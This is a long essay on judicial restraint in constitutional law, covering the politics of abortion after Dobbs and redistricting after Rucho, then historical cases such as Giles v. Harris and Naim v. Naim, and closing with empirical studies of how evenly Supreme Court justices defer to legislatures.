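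States then moved in opposite directions. At the start of 2026, thirteen had bans on abortion at nearly every stage of pregnancy, and four more had bans from about six weeks. Others added protections to their laws or constitutions. Supporters of abortion rights won the first seven statewide votes after the ruling, including those in conservative Kansas and Kentucky. In November 2024 they won in seven states and lost in Florida, Nebraska and South Dakota. Missouri voters protected abortion that year, and the state's legislators have asked them to reconsider in November 2026.

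The question went to people who could answer it, but their power to do so varied by state. In Florida, 57 percent of voters supported an amendment to protect abortion, but the state requires 60 percent, so the six-week ban stayed in force. Voters in Texas and Tennessee can't put an amendment on the ballot themselves, so they have to persuade or replace the legislators who passed the bans.

Some of the laws that applied after *Dobbs* were very old, such as the 1849 law that led clinics in Wisconsin to stop providing abortions. The state's Democratic governor and Republican legislature both said they disliked parts of that law. In the model, two sides who want to move a law in the same direction will agree on a change. But when Republicans proposed exceptions for rape and incest, the governor promised a veto because he didn't want to approve the rest of the ban. He also had a lawsuit against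 the ban under way. Lower-court rulings allowed clinics to reopen in 2023, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2025 that later laws had replaced the old one. The model leaves out people who refuse a small improvement because they hope for a larger one or don't want to put their names to what remains.

Legislators in Arizona acted faster than those in Wisconsin. In April 2024 Arizona's supreme court held that prosecutors could enforce a near-total abortion ban from 1864, and the legislature repealed it within a month. Both states' laws dated from before women could vote, so the women they affected had no say in passing them. Later generations had a say in whether to keep them, but in Wisconsin that didn't produce a decision.

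The majority in *Dobbs* argued that women have political power, noting that they cast more than half of Mississippi's votes in 2020. That is a good answer to the claim that legislatures can ignore women, but a weaker one for pregnant teenagers too young to vote. Opponents of abortion would add that the unborn can't vote either. The two sides disagree about who is unrepresented, so counting votes can't show whether everyone affected was heard.

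### Electoral districts after Rucho

The defense is weakest when the complaint is about elections themselves. In much of the United States, state legislators draw the districts for Congress and often for their own seats. A party can pack its opponents' voters into a few districts and spread its own efficiently over the rest, a practice called gerrymandering. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), voters challenged maps that Republicans had drawn in North Carolina and Democrats had drawn in Maryland. Republicans drew the North Carolina map to win ten of thirteen seats, and one of the legislators in charge said he chose ten because he didn't think it was possible to draw a map that gave them eleven.

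In Rucho v. Common Cause, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal courts can't decide whether an electoral map is too partisan, because they have no legal standard for doing so. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the ruling did not condone excessive gerrymandering, and that state courts, independent commissions and Congress could still act against it. Justice Kagan answered in dissent that politicians who had won power through such maps were unlikely to change them.

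Roberts was partly right about the alternatives. Voters in Michigan and Colorado had created independent commissions in 2018, and those commissions drew the maps after the 2020 census. But voters in Texas and North Carolina cannot put such a measure on the ballot without the legislature. In 2022 North Carolina's supreme court struck down partisan maps under the state constitution. That November's elections changed the court's majority, and in 2023 the new majority reversed the ruling, relying partly on *Rucho*.

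Roberts cited a bill requiring independent commissions as evidence that Congress might act. The House passed a version in 2021, but Senate Republicans blocked it with a filibuster. Five years later, as Roll Call reports, Democratic Senator Cory Booker was still blaming the filibuster for stopping laws against gerrymandering.

Legislators normally redraw districts once a decade, after the census. In August 2025 Texas Republicans, at President Trump's urging, adopted a new map that aimed to win them five more seats. California's Democrats answered with a map designed to win five seats for their party. Because an independent commission draws California's districts, they needed voters' permission to set its map aside, and nearly two-thirds of voters gave it that November. Republican legislators in Missouri and North Carolina also redrew their maps, and North Carolina's aimed to win the party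 eleven of the state's fourteen seats. But legislators sometimes turn down such an advantage. Indiana's senate, where Republicans hold a large majority, refused to redraw the state's map.

*Rucho* also gave states a convenient defense against claims that a map sorted voters by race, which federal courts could still hear. A panel of judges blocked the Texas map on that ground in November 2025, and Texas replied that its motive was partisan. The Supreme Court let Texas use the map the next month and let California use its own in February 2026. Later that year the justices limited the creation of districts in which members of a racial minority form the majority, which removed some of the remaining grounds for challenging a map in court.

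California's voters at least made a decision. Texans who object to their map have to seek a new one from the legislators it was meant to help, through elections in which many of their votes will count for little, so the decision was returned to them in name only. That doesn't show that *Rucho* was wrong, because judges who can't find a workable standard might do more harm by inventing one. But the justices needed to defend the ruling on that ground, and suggesting that others would solve the problem added little to the defense.

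### Sending a question back with a reason to answer it

Judges have options between settling a question and leaving it alone. The Australian legal scholar Rosalind Dixon argues that they should help when a democracy fails to respond to its citizens. She calls one such failure "burdens of inertia". Legislators may leave in place a law that most people want changed, because other subjects seem more urgent or because their party is divided and wants to avoid a vote. Dixon wants judges to intervene more readily in such cases and to hold back when a law results from "reasoned and recent" debate.

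In 2005, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was unconstitutional, but gave Parliament twelve months to write a new law. If Parliament did nothing, the existing marriage law would automatically include those couples, so legislators could not keep the exclusion by failing to act. Parliament passed its own law just before the deadline.

In 2011, Colombia's Constitutional Court gave Congress two years to legislate for same-sex couples and said that if it didn't, couples could formalize their unions before judges and notaries. Congress passed no law. Officials then disagreed about whether those unions were marriages, and the court had to settle the matter in 2016. A deadline works better when everyone knows what will happen if legislators miss it.

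Hickey (2024), in *Beware these Dworkinian Wolves (in 'Neo-Elyian' Clothing)*, objects that Dixon's judges would choose whichever reading of the constitution they thought best for democracy. He thinks citizens who lose will accept a ruling only if judges reach it by legal reasoning that doesn't depend on liking the result. He worries most when judges have to decide what most people want. A bill may fail because legislators are avoiding a popular reform, or because they considered the reform and rejected it, and judges could mistake one for the other.

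The law professor Einer Elhauge proposes that when a statute is unclear and judges can't tell what the legislature would want, they should sometimes choose the reading more likely to make the legislature respond. Usually this means ruling against the side with better access to legislators. The old rule that judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor has this effect, because prosecutors who lose can ask for a clearer law, and legislators listen to them more than to defendants.

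Suppose that the poker statute is unclear, and that prosecutors who lose such a case persuade the legislature to reconsider 60 times in 100, while players who lose succeed only 5 times in 100. Reading the law in the players' favor then makes the legislature far more likely to decide the question. It also makes the legislature's later silence slightly better evidence that legislators accept the ruling.

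In the deadlock model, judges who can't choose between readings at 1 and 5 can hand the decision back by choosing 1, the more extreme reading, because the legislature and the governor would then pass 6. A ruling at 5 would be final, since the legislature and the governor would deadlock over changing it, even though the judges might think it the more modest choice. But if the judges choose 1, people have to live under a rule that almost nobody wants until the new law passes. If the judges have misjudged the politics and no law passes, they have made things worse.

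Elhauge's method is therefore safest when the temporary rule is lenient. If judges wrongly read the poker law in the players' favor, some players escape fines that the legislature would have imposed. But if judges read it harshly to make the legislature respond, they are fining people for that purpose.

Christiansen and Eskridge would go further and have judges decide close statutory cases in favor of people whom legislators tend to overlook, such as prisoners. They also suggest that Congress let six justices certify a statutory question for its attention. If the relevant committees in both chambers then approved a bill, each chamber would have to vote on it, without a filibuster. This would help when legislators had neglected a question or a minority of senators was blocking action on it. It wouldn't help if committee members didn't want to approve a bill, and a bill that passed both chambers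 would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

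## Cases in which courts held back and injustice stayed in force

Jackson Giles, a Black man in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for himself and more than five thousand others after the county's registrars refused to enroll them to vote. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court left the question to the people who were keeping him from voting. The case is the oldest of seven well-known cases, five American and two Indian, in which a country's highest court held back and a practice that most lawyers now condemn continued. The judges left the main question unanswered in three of these cases and decided it in the government's favor in the other four.

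### Three refusals to decide

Alabama's constitution of 1901 set an easy test for men who registered before 1903. Veterans, their descendants and men of good character qualified and kept the vote for life. Later applicants faced harder tests of literacy, employment or property. Giles said the registrars had admitted all the white men under the easy test and turned away qualified Black men because of their race.

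Justice Holmes, who two years later voted to uphold New York's limit on bakers' hours, wrote that a court could not order the registrars to enroll Giles. If the scheme was a fraud, as Giles claimed, the Court could not add another name to a fraudulent list. If most white Alabamans meant to keep Black men from voting, "a name on a piece of paper" would not stop them unless the Court sent officers to supervise elections. Holmes wrote that relief had to come from the people of Alabama, or from Congress and the president. He expressed no opinion on whether the scheme was constitutional.

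Holmes's first reason is weak, because the Court could have declared the whole scheme void without enrolling anyone under it. Justice Brewer objected in dissent that Giles kept his rights even though registrars had treated many others the same way. An essay on the history site Bunk adds that Holmes sent Giles to the people of Alabama for relief when the dispute was about who counted as the people of Alabama. Holmes had left open a suit for damages, but when Giles brought one, the Court turned that away too.

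Black Alabamans waited sixty-two years, until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965. *How Brown Changed Race Relations* (Klarman, 1994) reports that the share of eligible Black people registered in Alabama rose from 23 percent in 1964 to 51 percent in 1966. The act let the federal government send officials to register voters and watch the polls, the kind of supervision Holmes had thought courts couldn't provide.

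In *Colegrove v. Green* (1946), voters challenged congressional districts that Illinois had not redrawn since 1901. The largest held about 914,000 people and the smallest about 112,000, so a vote in the smallest counted roughly eight times as much as one in the largest. Four of the seven participating justices voted to dismiss the suit. Justice Frankfurter, writing for three of the four, said that courts should stay out of "this political thicket" and that voters should look to their legislature or to Congress.

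Illinois redrew its districts the year after *Colegrove*. But Tennessee had also left its state legislative districts unchanged since 1901, and by the early 1960s about 40 percent of its voters could elect 63 of the 99 members of the lower house. Tennessee voters could not put a reform on the ballot themselves, so they depended on legislators who owed their seats to the old districts, much as voters would after *Rucho*. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), sixteen years after *Colegrove*, the Supreme Court held, over Frankfurter's dissent, that federal courts could hear complaints about unequal districts.

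Justice Frankfurter had also done more than anyone else to keep the Court from deciding *Naim v. Naim*. Ham Say Naim, a Chinese sailor, had married a white woman in North Carolina. When she sought a divorce in Virginia, a judge annulled the marriage under the state's Racial Integrity Act of 1924. Virginia's highest court upheld the annulment, finding nothing in the federal Constitution to stop a state from preventing "a mongrel breed of citizens".

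Naim's case reached the Supreme Court as a mandatory appeal, a type Congress later abolished. Dorr (1998), in *Principled Expediency*, reconstructs what happened from the justices' private papers. Justice Burton's clerk told him that nobody could honestly call the constitutional claim insubstantial. Frankfurter conceded that it was not obviously insubstantial, but he feared that a ruling on interracial marriage would hamper enforcement of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation. In November 1955 the justices first voted five to four to dismiss the appeal. A week later seven of them agreed to send the case back instead. In their unsigned order, *Naim v. Naim* (1955), they cited gaps in the record about the couple's ties to Virginia.

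Virginia's court refused to reopen the case, and newspapers in the state celebrated its defiance. In March 1956 the justices again split five to four and dismissed the appeal, saying it lacked "a properly presented federal question". Chief Justice Warren had his clerk draft a dissent that called the dismissal "completely impermissible" but never published it.

Two years later Mildred and Richard Loving, a Black woman and a white man, married in Washington and went home to Virginia, where the police arrested them. In January 1959 a judge sentenced them to a year in jail, but suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state and not return together for twenty-five years. *A Less Than Perfect Union* (2024) notes that Virginia's highest court treated *Naim* as precedent when the Lovings challenged their convictions. That precedent was the state court's own ruling, which the U.S. Supreme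 Court had left standing, but Dorr argues that the state's judges also took the Supreme Court's dismissal of the appeal as tacit acceptance of the ban on interracial marriage. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, eleven years after it dismissed Naim's appeal.

### Four approvals

In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), eight justices upheld a Pennsylvania school board's decision to expel two children who refused to salute the flag. The children, aged twelve and ten, were Jehovah's Witnesses who thought the salute was idolatry. Frankfurter wrote that a ruling for them would make the Court "the school board for the country".

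Mobs attacked Witnesses in many towns over the following weeks. In 1942 West Virginia's education board made the salute compulsory in a resolution that took much of its wording from Frankfurter's opinion. The ruling had only allowed such a policy, but officials used it as an argument for adopting one, which is an example of what Bickel feared from judicial approval. The Court overruled *Gobitis* in 1943, after three justices changed their minds and two new ones joined them.

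*Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) began when a policeman in Atlanta found Michael Hardwick in his own bedroom with another man. Georgia punished sodomy with up to twenty years in prison. Prosecutors did not pursue the case, but Hardwick challenged the law and lost by five votes to four. Justice White warned that the Court comes closest to illegitimacy when it makes constitutional law with little basis in the text. He also denied that American tradition supported the right Hardwick claimed, so his opinion was partly a ruling on the merits. Justice Powell, who had cast a deciding vote, later said he had probably made a mistake. The Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). By then legislatures and state courts had reduced the number of states with such laws from 25 to 13, and Georgia's supreme court had struck down the law Hardwick challenged in 1998.

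In June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in India. It jailed opponents without trial and suspended the right to go to court to enforce the constitution's protection of personal liberty. Nine high courts held that prisoners could still ask a judge whether their detention was lawful. In *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (1976), India's Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to one. The government's lawyer accepted during argument that, on his view, a prisoner would have no remedy even if a policeman unlawfully killed him. The judges did not rule on whether any particular detention was justified, but they approved barring the prisoners from court.

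The government detained more than 100,000 people during the emergency, which ended eleven months after the ruling, when voters voted Indira Gandhi out of office. The next parliament amended the constitution to prevent future governments from doing the same. India's Supreme Court did not formally overrule the decision until 2017.

The same court decided *Koushal v. Naz Foundation* in December 2013. Four years earlier, the Delhi High Court had held that an 1860 penal law could not apply to consenting adults of the same sex. The national government accepted that ruling, but private citizens appealed. Two judges restored the law, saying that courts should presume statutes valid and that Parliament was free to repeal this one. They also noted that Parliament had often amended the penal code without changing the section, and they drew an inference from that silence, as American judges have done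 with Congress. Five judges unanimously overruled the decision in *Navtej Singh Johar* in September 2018.

### What leaving the lower court alone would have done

| Case | Kind of restraint | Who had won in the court below | What brought the change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Giles* | Non-decision | Officials | Congress | 62 years |
| *Gobitis* | Approval | The children | The same court | 3 years |
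| *Colegrove* | Non-decision | Officials | The same court | 16 years |
| *Naim* | Non-decision | The wife, under the state's ban | The same court | 11 years |
| *Bowers* | Approval | Hardwick | The same court, after many states | 17 years |
| *Jabalpur* | Approval | The prisoners | Voters | 11 months |
| *Koushal* | Approval | Opponents of the law | The same court | Nearly 5 years |

In all four approvals, lower courts had ruled for the people challenging the government, and the high court had to overturn those rulings to defer to a school board, a legislature or a cabinet. If the judges in *Koushal* had let the lower court's ruling stand, the colonial law would have remained unenforceable against consenting adults. So although these cases are good evidence against deferring to governments, they are poor evidence against judges who leave the existing legal position unchanged.

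The durations support Bickel less well. He thought a refusal to rule would keep a question open for an early answer, but the injustices lasted longer after the three refusals (a median of sixteen years) than after the four approvals (a median of about four). Seven cases can't establish a pattern, and any court would have found it hard to put right the wrong in *Giles*. Still, a refusal can leave people waiting for a generation, while a bad ruling at least gives opponents something definite to attack, as Jehovah's Witnesses did within three years.

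### How judges explain enforcing what they hate

Frankfurter was a Jew who had come to America as a child. In his dissent from the 1943 flag salute decision, he wrote that a member of history's most persecuted minority was unlikely to be indifferent to freedom, but that his own views were irrelevant to his duty as a judge. American judges had made similar statements about slavery a century earlier.

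Robert Cover's *Justice Accused* (1975) studies judges who opposed slavery but still sent people back to it under the Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850. In *Justice Accused at 45*, Levinson and Graber describe the judges' problem as a "moral-formal dilemma", a conflict between what they thought right and what they thought the law required. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, had freed an enslaved child whose owner had brought her into the state. But in 1851 he refused to free Thomas Sims, who had escaped from Georgia, and federal officers returned Sims to slavery.

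Cover found that such judges tended to explain themselves in three ways. They raised the stakes of obeying the law, for example by warning that disobedience would break up the Union. They described their job as more mechanical than it was. And they assigned responsibility to others, usually Congress or the framers of the Constitution. Cover drew on dissonance theory, a psychological account of how people reduce the discomfort of acting against their beliefs. A reviewer in VQR admired his legal history but found this part of the argument less successful.

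The explanations alone can't show whether a judge was evading responsibility, because each may be true. The Constitution did contain a clause on returning fugitives, and the Union did break up. A judge who sincerely read that clause as binding was ruling on the law, not exercising restraint in the sense used here. A better test is whether he also passed over legal grounds for helping the fugitive. The act of 1850 provided plenty. It gave the accused no jury, and it paid the official who heard the case ten dollars for sending someone south and five for letting him go. A judge who thought such a hearing unlawful could have said so without claiming a power to abolish slavery.

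The later cases contain similar explanations. Holmes told Giles that others would have to help him, and Frankfurter wrote in *Gobitis* that national security rested on national unity. But *Naim* reversed the antislavery judges' dilemma. Frankfurter told his colleagues that he faced a conflict between "moral and technical legal considerations", meaning that the technical law required a decision while the moral need to protect *Brown* counseled delay. The justices who avoided the case therefore could not claim that the law had compelled them to do so.

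### Whether the delay protected Brown

Frankfurter's fear for *Brown* was reasonable in 1956. Southern politicians were warning that mixed classrooms would lead to mixed marriages, and on the day the justices dismissed *Naim*, about a hundred southern members of Congress issued a manifesto against *Brown*. Some committed opponents of segregation also thought the timing was wrong. According to Oxford University Press, Thurgood Marshall, who had argued *Brown*, wanted civil rights lawyers to concentrate on schools, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund stayed out of *Naim*. Philip Elman, a government lawyer who thought the marriage ban plainly unconstitutional, told Frankfurter that it was the wrong moment. Naim's lawyer, David Carliner, disagreed, pointing out that the justices had already decided *Brown* and that his case could not undo it.

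Whether the delay helped depends on how much enforcement there was to protect. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg collected the figures in *The Hollow Hope* (1991), and Klarman reproduces many of them. They give the share of Black schoolchildren in the South who attended school with any white children:

| School year | Share |
|---|---|
| 1959–60 | 0.16 percent |
| 1963–64 | 1.2 percent |
| 1965–66 | 6.1 percent |
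| 1968–69 | 32.0 percent |
| 1972–73 | 91.3 percent |

In South Carolina, Alabama and Mississippi, not one Black child attended an integrated public grade school in 1962–63. Border states moved faster, and in Kentucky 54 percent of Black children attended integrated schools by 1963–64. Rosenberg attributes the later rise in the South mainly to federal money. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let officials withhold federal funds from segregated schools, and an education act in 1965 greatly increased those funds. By 1967–68 they supplied 17 to 20 percent of school budgets in the three most resistant states. Klarman warns that the figures overstate the change because they count a school with a handful of white pupils as integrated.

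Rosenberg concluded that courts can do little to change society without support from the other branches of government. But the first decade he studied partly reflects the effect of a bold ruling followed by a cautious remedy, which makes it an imperfect test of judicial power. In 1955 the justices told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed" but set no deadline, and then said very little more for years. We can't tell from his figures what a firmer Court would have achieved, though the resistance it would have met makes quick success doubtful.

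Klarman accepts that *Brown* had little direct effect on southern schools and doubts that it did much to inspire the civil rights movement. Membership of the NAACP, the largest civil rights organization, had already grown from 50,000 in 1940 to 450,000 in 1946, and newspapers reported more civil rights demonstrations a year in the late 1940s than in the late 1950s. He thinks *Brown* mattered because of the backlash, which destroyed moderate politics in the South and helped elect officials who would do almost anything to defend segregation. When some of these officials turned dogs and fire hoses on peaceful marchers in the 1960s, television viewers in the North demanded the laws that ended legal segregation.

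*Hopelessly Hollow History*, a 1994 reply by the historian David Garrow, attributed Klarman's thesis to a "professorial urge for interpretive novelty", as *Does the Supreme Court Matter?* recounts. Garrow's *Happy Birthday Brown v. Board of Education* (2004) disputed Klarman's view that the Court has little influence on American society. Accounts from people in the movement also count against Klarman. Martin Luther King wrote in 1958 that *Brown* had given hope to millions, and the Birmingham minister Fred Shuttlesworth dated his own activism from it. Klarman replies that activists were just as likely to name other events, such as the lynching of Emmett Till in 1955. He also points out that the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 followed a model from before *Brown*. But the boycotters won because federal judges, relying on *Brown*, struck down segregation on the buses.

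Klarman's thesis gives Frankfurter some support. If a ruling on schools could do so much to radicalize southern politics, a ruling on marriage two years later might have made things worse. But southern states were barely obeying *Brown* anyway, so it is hard to name anything that dismissing *Naim* preserved. Segregationists didn't soften in return, and Virginia's court responded to the first order by defying review of its judgments.

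The harm from the delay is easier to identify, though nobody can count the couples who moved away or never married. In 1955, 29 states had bans in force. By 1967 only 16 did, mostly because western states had repealed theirs. All 16 had also required segregated schools in 1954. So legislatures did use the time to reconsider, as Bickel hoped, but mainly where a ruling would have provoked the least resistance. The Lovings lived in one of the 16 states that kept their bans, and as Dworkin argued, the strategy left people like them to bear the harm of waiting.

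Waiting two or three years to protect *Brown* would have been defensible given what the justices knew in 1956. But as Gunther objected, they could not lawfully turn away a mandatory appeal for that reason, so they cited gaps in the record instead. Neither the lawyers nor the public could connect that explanation to *Brown* or argue about it. The order also gave the justices no occasion to ask, in 1960 or 1963, whether the danger had passed.

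### What a list of bad cases can prove

When a court held back and an injustice continued, a ruling might not have ended it any sooner. To use invented odds, if a ruling for Giles in 1903 had only a one-in-ten chance of winning Black Alabamans the vote, the refusal delayed their voting by about six years on average (0.1 × 62), rather than sixty-two. A ruling for Naim would have required little more than that clerks issue marriage licenses and prosecutors leave couples alone. If it had a nine-in-ten chance of working, the dismissal delayed couples' right to marry by about ten years on average (0.9 × 11). The difference in odds illustrates why Rosenberg's findings about schools don't carry over to every kind of case. Desegregating a school system took the cooperation of thousands of hostile officials, while after *Lawrence* prosecutors only had to stop bringing charges.

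Holmes may also have been too pessimistic about voting. In 1944 the Court struck down whites-only primaries. According to Klarman, Black registration in the former Confederate states rose from 151,000 in 1940 to 900,000 in 1950. The war and migration to cities also contributed, but the ruling removed a barrier that southern legislators had shown no sign of removing.

The larger problem is that the list contains only cases that ended badly. Historians remember *Giles* because the injustice lasted and *Gobitis* because the Court reversed itself. If a court upholds a bad law and the legislature repeals it soon afterward, hardly anybody writes about the case. This also makes the table's fourth column misleading. The same court brought the change in five of the seven cases, but a list like this is likely to include famous reversals.

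Courts have also entrenched injustice by intervening. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. The Court had first planned a narrow opinion applying Missouri's law to Scott's claim that living on free soil had freed him. Scott would have lost either way, but the narrow opinion would not have limited Congress's power or denied citizenship to free Black people. Reversing the broader ruling took a civil war and two constitutional amendments.

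In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), eight justices struck down a federal law that banned racial discrimination in inns, theaters and trains. It took Congress until 1964, eighty-one years later, to pass a comparable law that survived. This delay was longer than the one after *Giles*, and judges caused it by overruling legislators who had tried to protect Black citizens.

Adding these two cases doesn't settle which policy does more harm. We would need to know how often each one fails. Suppose a court upholds 900 laws and strikes down 100. If seven of the laws it upholds are gravely unjust, deference has failed less than 1 percent of the time. If two of its interventions entrench an injustice, intervention has failed 2 percent of the time. Deference would then have failed in more cases but at a lower rate. Different totals could reverse the result, and no one can fill in the real ones without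 first deciding which laws were unjust.

Hindsight makes it easy to recognize the injustice in these cases, since hardly any lawyer now defends Virginia's ban on interracial marriage or the reasoning of *Dred Scott*. It doesn't help with abortion, where the two sides still disagree about whether *Roe v. Wade* or *Dobbs* was the judicial disaster.

The list does show that courts can do harm by holding back, because elected officials may not soon correct the injustice, and they did not for the Lovings or for Giles. Four justices were ready to hear *Naim* in 1956, so any of the other five who thought the ban unconstitutional shares some responsibility for the Lovings' conviction three years later.

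## Whether judges apply restraint evenly

Justice Frankfurter insisted that his sympathies had no bearing on his votes to uphold laws, but Carle thinks other justices exercise restraint only when it suits them. Political scientists have tested that claim by counting judges' votes.

### Comparing laws a judge likes with laws she dislikes

A judge who believes in restraint should uphold laws she dislikes almost as often as laws she likes. Suppose Judge A upholds 90 percent of the laws she probably favors and 30 percent of those she probably dislikes, while Judge B upholds 80 percent and 70 percent. The gap is 60 percentage points for A and 10 for B, so B applies restraint much more evenly.

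A raw count of the laws each judge strikes down can make the judge who applies restraint less evenly look more restrained. If A likes 80 of the 100 laws she reviews, and upholds 72 of those and 6 of the 20 she dislikes, she strikes down 22. If B likes only 20 of his 100, and upholds 16 of those and 56 of the 80 he dislikes, he strikes down 28. A looks more restrained only because she reviewed fewer laws that she disliked.

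The same thing happens on real courts. Epstein and Landes (2012), in *Was There Ever Such a Thing as Judicial Self-Restraint?*, collected 647 cases from the Supreme Court's 1937 to 2009 terms in which the justices considered whether a federal law was constitutional. They sorted the laws into liberal and conservative ones and worked out what share of each kind every justice voted to strike down. These are five of the justices:

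| Justice | Conservative laws struck down | Liberal laws struck down | All laws struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 63 percent | 11 percent | 23 percent |
| Jackson | 41 percent | 35 percent | 38 percent |
| Powell | 23 percent | 19 percent | 22 percent |
| Blackmun | 30 percent | 8 percent | 23 percent |
| Rehnquist | 13 percent | 44 percent | 23 percent |

Powell, Blackmun and Rehnquist have almost the same totals, but only Powell treated liberal and conservative laws alike. Frank Murphy, a liberal whom President Roosevelt appointed, looks far more restrained than Jackson in the last column because he reviewed 65 liberal laws and only 19 conservative ones. If he had reviewed equal numbers of each and struck them down at the same rates, his total would have been 37 percent, about the same share as Jackson. Epstein and Landes call justices like Murphy "opportunistic" restraintists.

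Epstein and Martin (2012), in *Is the Roberts Court Especially Activist?*, point out another flaw in popular tallies of judicial activism. Many count only how often a justice joined the majority when the Court struck down a law. A justice who nearly always votes with the majority would look like an activist by that measure, even if she joined the majority just as readily when it upheld laws.

### What the votes show

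Epstein and Landes tested Richard Posner's claim that judicial restraint once existed and has since died out, and concluded that he was right. Between 1937 and 1952 the Court struck down 5 of the 174 federal laws it reviewed, about 3 percent. All five were conservative, as we might expect from mostly liberal justices, but the same justices upheld the other 54 conservative laws they reviewed. That record is hard to explain without some commitment to restraint.

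The Court struck down 24 percent of the federal laws it reviewed from 1953 to 2009, and 30 percent from 1986 onward. The justices also became less even-handed. Of the eighteen appointed before President Eisenhower took office in 1953, thirteen showed no statistically significant difference in how they treated liberal and conservative laws. The same was true of only seven of the twenty-four appointed since. By 2005, Sunstein thought that no sitting justice was committed to deferring to elected officials as a general rule, according to *Unmasking Judicial Extremism* (Tobias 2009).

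Frankfurter's votes look fairly even-handed. He voted to strike down 27 percent of conservative federal laws and 18 percent of liberal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scholar Harold Spaeth had earlier called Frankfurter's restraint a rationalization, partly because of his votes on how agencies regulated business. Epstein and Landes didn't study those cases, so their findings and Spaeth's could both be right.

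Epstein and Martin added state and local laws and studied the 1969 to 2009 terms. Their statistical model predicts that a very liberal justice would vote to strike down 76 percent of conservative laws and 17 percent of liberal ones, while a very conservative justice would vote to strike down 27 percent of conservative laws and 46 percent of liberal ones. When they tested twenty-one justices individually, eighteen leaned in the direction their politics would suggest. Epstein and Landes report that *Measuring Judicial Activism* (2009), Stefanie Lindquist and Frank Cross's book on federal, state and local laws from 1953 to 2001, reached a similar conclusion about most of the justices in that period.

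A court can still be restrained as a body when its members apply restraint unevenly. Howard and Segal (2004), in *A Preference for Deference?*, argued that the number of laws a court strikes down should be compared with how often it is asked to strike one down. They counted these requests in the briefs from ten terms. Many justices seemed to respond to them according to their politics. But the Court turned down most of the requests, and it never appeared to strike down a law without being asked.

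Congress passed 19,579 public laws between 1947 and 2009, and in those years the Supreme Court reviewed the constitutionality of federal laws in only 516 cases. These figures are a useful check on the claim that the Court constantly overrules Congress. The political scientist Keith Whittington wrote a history of such cases, *Repugnant Laws* (2019). According to a 2020 review in The American Interest, he thinks judicial review of federal laws had taken root by the late eighteenth century, so it isn't a recent seizure of power.

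Whittington's research also shows that some of these rulings changed little. His *Acts of Congress Invalidated* lists an 1809 case in which the justices refused to apply part of a 1789 statute to a lawsuit between two foreigners, although lawyers used to say that the Court struck down no federal law between *Marbury* in 1803 and *Dred Scott* in 1857. A simple count gives the 1809 ruling the same weight as *Dred Scott*.

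The strongest evidence against a purely political explanation comes from Keck's *Party, Policy, or Duty* (2007). Keck compared the justices who struck down 53 federal statutes in the Court's 1981 to 2005 terms with the legislators who had passed them. Party may explain why Republican appointees strike down a Democratic statute, and policy may explain why conservatives strike down a liberal one. But neither explanation fits well when liberal and conservative justices together strike down a statute that both parties supported. Keck found more cases of this third kind than of either of the others, and suggested that judges and legislators may see some questions differently because of their jobs.

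His study doesn't show how the same justices treated the laws they upheld, so it doesn't measure evenness. It does fit with Epstein and Landes's concession that the justices decide 30 to 40 percent of their cases unanimously. Epstein and Landes think the justices vote on political grounds only when the political stakes are high enough. If they are right, judges apply restraint least reliably in the disputes where they most often appeal to it.

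### Innocent explanations for a gap

A judge who upholds a higher percentage of the laws she likes than of the laws she dislikes isn't necessarily insincere, because her view of the Constitution may happen to protect more of the laws she likes. Lindquist, Smith and Cross (2007), in *The Rhetoric of Restraint and the Ideology of Activism*, studied 2,465 votes on federal, state and local laws from 1986 to 2004, when Rehnquist was chief justice. Even after allowing for whether a justice would like the policy, they found that conservatives deferred more to state legislatures than to Congress. A justice who sincerely believes that the Constitution limits Congress more tightly than the states would also vote that way.

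Other evidence makes this defense harder to accept for the whole group. Federal courts can also override a state law because it conflicts with a federal one or burdens trade between states. Joondeph (2008), in *Federalism, the Rehnquist Court, and the Modern Republican Party*, finds that the justices who championed the states in other cases were largely indifferent to state independence in these. Howard and Segal, in *An Original Look at Originalism*, found that justices typically accepted arguments based on the Constitution's text or its framers' intentions when one political side made them, and not when the other did. This weakens the alternative defense that a justice follows text or intent wherever they lead.

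A judge's restraint can also depend on whose decision is under review. In the study by Lindquist and colleagues, Justices Breyer and Thomas each voted to strike down about 44 percent of the statutes they reviewed, but Thomas voted against federal agencies 43 percent of the time and Breyer 30 percent. Counting only statutes would therefore make the two look equally restrained.

An official rule of deference doesn't guarantee that judges will defer evenly. For forty years, the Supreme Court's *Chevron* doctrine required judges to accept any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. Miles and Sunstein (2006) concluded in *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?* that the doctrine had not kept judges' policy views out of these cases, as many lawyers had expected it to.

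Case selection is a more serious difficulty. The justices pick most of their cases, and they often pick one because they want to reverse the ruling below. The party that asked for review won 63 percent of the cases decided between 1946 and 2009. Suppose Judge A dislikes 100 challenged laws but thinks 90 are so plainly valid that she votes not to hear those cases. She hears the other ten and strikes down seven. Researchers will record that she upheld only 30 percent of the laws she disliked, though she left 93 of the 100 in force.

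Refusals of this kind don't appear in the voting studies, and they may matter more now than when researchers assembled most of this evidence. According to *Why Does the Supreme Court Uphold So Many Laws*, the Court reviewed about nine federal statutes a year under Rehnquist and has reviewed fewer than four a year under Roberts. Challengers also choose when to sue, and may wait for friendlier justices.

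Researchers also have to decide which laws a judge likes. Epstein and Landes inferred a law's ideology from the Court's rulings. If a ruling that struck down a law counted as liberal, they classed the law as conservative. This works well for the Voting Rights Act, which they classed as liberal, but less well for limits on campaign spending, which some liberals support as a protection for democracy and others oppose as a restriction on speech.

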